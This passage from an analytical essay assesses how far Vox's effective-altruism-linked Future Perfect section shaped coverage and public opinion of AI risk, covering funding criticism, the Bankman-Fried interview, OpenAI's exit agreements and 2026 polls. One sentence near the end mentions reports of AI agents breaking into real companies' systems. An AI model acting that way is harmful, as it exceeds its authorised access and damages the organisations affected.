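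Her statement that Future Perfect would probably refuse money from the Centre for Effective Altruism or Open Philanthropy addresses a different problem. Refusing the money would spare the writers from worrying about offending those two funders, but it would not change what they already believed. The section later accepted some of the movement's money anyway.

### The Bankman-Fried interview

FTX's collapse tested Piper's promise to report on wrongdoing within effective altruism. In November 2022, days after the company filed for bankruptcy, she questioned Sam Bankman-Fried in Twitter direct messages, and Vox published the exchange. He dismissed financial regulators with an obscenity and agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. He later complained that he had been talking to a friend and had not meant the messages to be public.

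The interview badly damaged Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, whose family foundation was also funding Future Perfect. This is good evidence that neither the grant nor Piper's loyalties stopped her from publishing. Her place in the movement may even have helped, if it made him more willing to talk.

The interview is weaker evidence that the section could have uncovered the fraud. FTX had already failed when Piper wrote to Sam Bankman-Fried, and CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, had started the collapse by publishing revelations about his trading firm's finances. Holding a powerful ally to account is hardest before everyone knows that something is wrong, and the interview can't show how well the section would have done that.

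### Critics of EA-funded media

A New York Post investigation of 14 May 2026, reproduced on the blog Awesome Capital as *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026), alleged that Vox and Future Perfect both "got seed money from EA-aligned groups", including Bankman-Fried's foundation. This gets the history wrong. Rockefeller, which was not particularly oriented towards EA, paid for the section's launch, and the Bankman-Fried grant came nearly four years later, after Klein had left for *The New York Times*.

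The Post made a stronger case when it quoted Klein's views on funding. In March 2021 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that foundation money was good for journalism and that he liked "trying to build institutions inside institutions", which fairly describes Future Perfect. The Post said Klein had not responded to its request for comment, and it quoted no reply from Vox. The closest thing to an answer is Vox's general policy that grants do not influence its journalists' work.

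Most of the Post's article concerned other programmes, particularly the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters it places in newsrooms. Tarbell says its donors have no editorial control, but OpenAI complained to NBC News about a story by a Tarbell fellow, as Roush (2025) relayed in *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*. The Future of Life Institute, which funds Tarbell and warns about the dangers of AI, appeared in the story. An editor could disclose that specific conflict in a sentence.

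Other critics have relied on broader suspicions. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics in the 2025 fellows' articles, as expected of a fellowship in AI journalism. Kessler (2026), in *'Effective Altruism' Is Another Term for Media Bias*, accuses the effective altruism movement of placing journalists in newsrooms to tell the public that AI "will kill us all". Both complaints are about reporters whom an outside organisation selects and pays, whereas Future Perfect's writers are Vox employees.

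Freethink proposes a more useful test, which is whether journalists tell readers who is warning about AI, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for that person's work. Vox has done fairly well on the first two. In its 2025 series *Good Robot*, Piper described how rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning, had persuaded the overlapping community of effective altruists to make AI a priority. But Vox has become less open about its funding since it published its list of major donors in 2021.

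## How far the section changed coverage of AI risk

Future Perfect could have influenced the discussion of AI risk by reaching readers, by giving teachers something to assign, or by changing what journalists reported. The evidence is weakest for readers, stronger for teaching, though only within effective altruism, and strongest for journalism, where one of Piper's later reports changed a company's behaviour within days.

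### Readers

In her October 2019 talk, Piper said that about 10,000 people read almost everything the section published. Popular articles reached many more, and within days about 2.5 million people had seen one she wrote about opposition to plant-based meat. She gave no figure for the explainer and said only that AI "does pretty well". Audiences varied so much between articles that this gives little idea of how many people read the explainer. She also said that Barack Obama had recommended some of the section's articles and that senators often shared ones about their own policies, but she didn't say whether any of these were about AI.

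Piper's strongest evidence of an effect on readers was the roughly $250,000 in donations that GiveWell's donors credited to Vox in 2018. She thought the true amount was probably much higher, because some people give directly to the recommended charities and others don't fill in the box asking why they gave. She also warned against crediting all of it to Future Perfect, which had existed for less than three months of that year, although those months included the main giving season.

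Even an exact count of these donations would not measure the explainer's effect, because the money went to GiveWell's recommended charities, which mostly work on global health. Vox also published the explainer on 21 December, with only ten days left in the year.

As a more direct test, Piper suggested that in five years effective altruists might be able to ask whether anyone at their conferences was there because of Future Perfect. The movement's own survey includes a similar question about where people first heard of effective altruism. The research group Rethink Priorities got 2,137 answers to it in 2019, the year after the section opened, and the most common was personal contact, at 14%.

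In Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, 13.1% of respondents first came across effective altruism in a book, article or blog post. The article named most often was Peter Singer's 1972 philosophy essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", with 13 mentions. Articles from news outlets came next, and the outlets listed were *The New York Times*, the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The Atlantic*. Vox was not on the list, but Piper's own blog, *The Unit of Caring*, was among the three most-mentioned blogs.

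The 2024 answers were similar. Three people named Piper's blog. Of the 136 people who had found effective altruism through a podcast, about seven named *The Ezra Klein Show*, which Klein hosted at Vox before taking it to *The New York Times*. Three others had first heard of effective altruism from articles about FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried.

Vox's absence from these lists is evidence against Future Perfect having brought many people into effective altruism, but it is weaker evidence about the section's effect on views of AI. If someone who already knew the movement read the explainer and changed their mind about AI risk, the survey would record only where they had first heard of effective altruism. It would also miss any effect on the friends of people choosing careers in AI safety, whom Piper had hoped to influence, because those friends would not fill in a survey for effective altruists.

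### Teaching

The *EA Handbook*, the movement's collection of introductory readings, added the explainer on 10 November 2020. It comes right after the introduction to the chapter on AI. The next reading is a 2023 article by Max Roser of Our World in Data about when experts expect human-level AI, so the editors have revised the chapter since 2020 and kept Piper's article near the front.

In July 2025, two people trying to read the explainer on Vox's site commented that they couldn't finish it because Vox wanted them to subscribe, and other users posted a link to an archived copy. Vox's growing reliance on paying members has made its best-known introduction to AI risk harder for newcomers to read.

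The explainer's place on the *EA Handbook*'s reading list is the clearest evidence of its lasting use. The movement's educators evidently thought it was a good explainer, and kbog and Gertler, who disagreed about the rest of the section, had both recommended Piper's work in 2019. But people who open the *Handbook* have already decided to learn about effective altruism. The listing suggests that the article helped interested people understand the argument, but it is much weaker evidence that the article reached or persuaded anyone else.

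The explainer has also aged as a teaching text, and students now need to read it alongside the experiments and incidents of recent years.

### Piper's later reporting

On 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vox published an article by Piper about AI researchers who were increasingly afraid of what they were creating. The timing supports the idea that Future Perfect was ahead of much of the press. When editors elsewhere needed someone to explain why AI researchers were worried, Piper had been doing so for four years. But her work may not have influenced their coverage, since other newsrooms could have gone straight to the researchers.

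Klein is the easiest link to trace between Future Perfect and a larger outlet. In a March 2023 *New York Times* column, he cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He wondered why anyone would keep building a technology they thought was that dangerous. Later that month he interviewed Piper about AI on his podcast, which gave her a much larger audience than the section's regular audience of 10,000.

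However, Klein is a poor test of whether Vox changed anyone's mind. He had helped create Future Perfect, so he was interested in its subjects before Piper wrote for it. He also wrote in the column that he had regularly spent time with people working on AI since moving to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018. Those conversations could have led him to the same view without the explainer.

Piper's reports on OpenAI in May 2024 are much stronger evidence. She revealed that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Employees who refused risked losing their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned) or being blocked from selling it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the provision on cancelling equity. Piper then published leaked documents and emails that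 cast doubt on his account.

Within about a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. It also removed the promise from its standard exit papers.

OpenAI's change clearly came after Piper's report and matched what she had exposed. The change also mattered for later coverage of AI risk, since former employees are among the few outsiders who know how a company handles safety, and many could now speak to reporters without risking most of their savings. Piper's report is better evidence of independent reporting than her interview with Bankman-Fried, because the public knew nothing about OpenAI's agreement until she wrote about it.

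Crediting the explainer with this story would overstate its influence. The same reporter wrote both, and Vox paid her to follow AI for years. That probably helped her understand why the agreement mattered and win the trust of people who had left OpenAI, but a good technology reporter elsewhere might have got the same story.

### Where the journalists went

Piper, Matthews and Klein, the three people Piper described in 2019 as effective altruists, have all left Vox. Klein left first, for *The New York Times*. By August 2025, Piper had moved to The Argument, a magazine edited by Jerusalem Demsas, where she has written often about how American states teach children to read. Vox continued Future Perfect without her and published its annual list of 25 notable people in 2025.

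In December 2025 Matthews joined Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money Piper had said Vox would probably turn down. He works for its Abundance & Growth fund, which is separate from its AI work. But he was working for one of the largest funders of AI safety when he published his April 2026 post retracting his old criticism of people worried about AI. His job is relevant to how much weight the post deserves, though it doesn't make the retraction insincere, particularly as he had been changing his mind since at least 2018.

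These moves could have spread Future Perfect's approach to other institutions, but people with those interests could equally have found jobs that suited them, as they might have done without the section. Matthews and Klein were both established journalists interested in effective altruism before it opened. The section more plausibly made a difference in Piper's case, because she came to Vox from a recruiting company and Future Perfect gave her a career in journalism.

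The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has since funded individual reporters in many newsrooms to cover AI, whereas Rockefeller's grant supported a small team at Vox that also wrote about subjects such as malaria and meat. In her 2019 talk, Piper said she wanted ventures like Future Perfect at organisations whose readers didn't overlap much with Vox's, and Tarbell comes close to this for AI.

Tarbell's model can add reporters faster and reach more kinds of reader. But its fellows depend on an outside body for both their jobs and their salaries, so OpenAI could attack a story by pointing to Tarbell's donors. A section like Future Perfect gives reporters colleagues and editors who know the subject, and time to develop sources. Piper's OpenAI reports came more than five years after she joined Vox, longer than any fellowship is likely to last.

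### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

If Future Perfect had greatly increased coverage of AI risk, the increase should have begun in 2019 or soon after, but the best-documented jump came after ChatGPT's launch. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. Media attention to AI, already historically high, rose tenfold in the second period. Articles also linked AI more closely with danger and gave more space to experts and political leaders.

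ChatGPT, which millions of people could try for themselves, explains that jump far better than a four-year-old article does. ChatGPT alone could just as easily have led journalists to write only about schools and jobs, but the public warnings of 2023 explain why they also wrote about extinction. In March, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

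After that, even a reporter with no interest in effective altruism had an obvious story, because the people building the technology had said it might kill everyone. The signatories didn't need Vox to learn about the argument, because many of them worked in the field Piper described, and she had relied on researchers like them for her explainer.

The press already knew about AI risk when Piper wrote her explainer in 2018, and readers already associated the worry with Elon Musk. Piper made the case calmer and easier to follow. She may well have improved some of the later coverage by giving other reporters a clear account to start from. Showing this would require asking those reporters where they learned the argument, or tracing her examples and phrasing through their articles.

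### The polls of 2026

In a poll Politico published on 16 September 2026, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

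The number soon appeared in many places. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* quoted it the same day but warned that majority opinion is a poor guide to whether the danger is real, and Forlini used it in *Fortune* a week later. All of these reports rely on Politico's single survey, so they don't confirm one another. Forlini also cited the poll when suggesting that anti-AI feeling had grown since the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism, but one survey can't show change over time.

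The timing of Public First's interviews suggests that public fear of AI had much more recent causes than Vox's coverage. Landymore (2026) recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, with support from Musk and Altman. *The New York Times* covered Amodei's essay on 12 September, the day before the interviews began. The public had also been hearing about AI agents breaking into real companies' systems.

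Respondents seem to have taken the industry's warnings seriously. About half thought AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity really believed it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. More respondents wanted to pause development (48%) than continue it (31%).

Other polls produced quite different numbers because their questions differed. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI, though people worried much more about humans using AI to hurt one another. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% held that view, and that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

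The Argument, Piper's new employer, surveyed 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June and reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Of those surveyed, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters can evidently say that AI may end humanity and still vote on something else, so even a successful effort to spread the belief might have changed little in politics.

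YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This is weak evidence that Vox, a liberal outlet, persuaded its own side, because in 2023, after more than four years of Future Perfect, liberals were no more worried than conservatives. The gap opened later, as ChatGPT's successors spread and a Republican president dismissed the danger.
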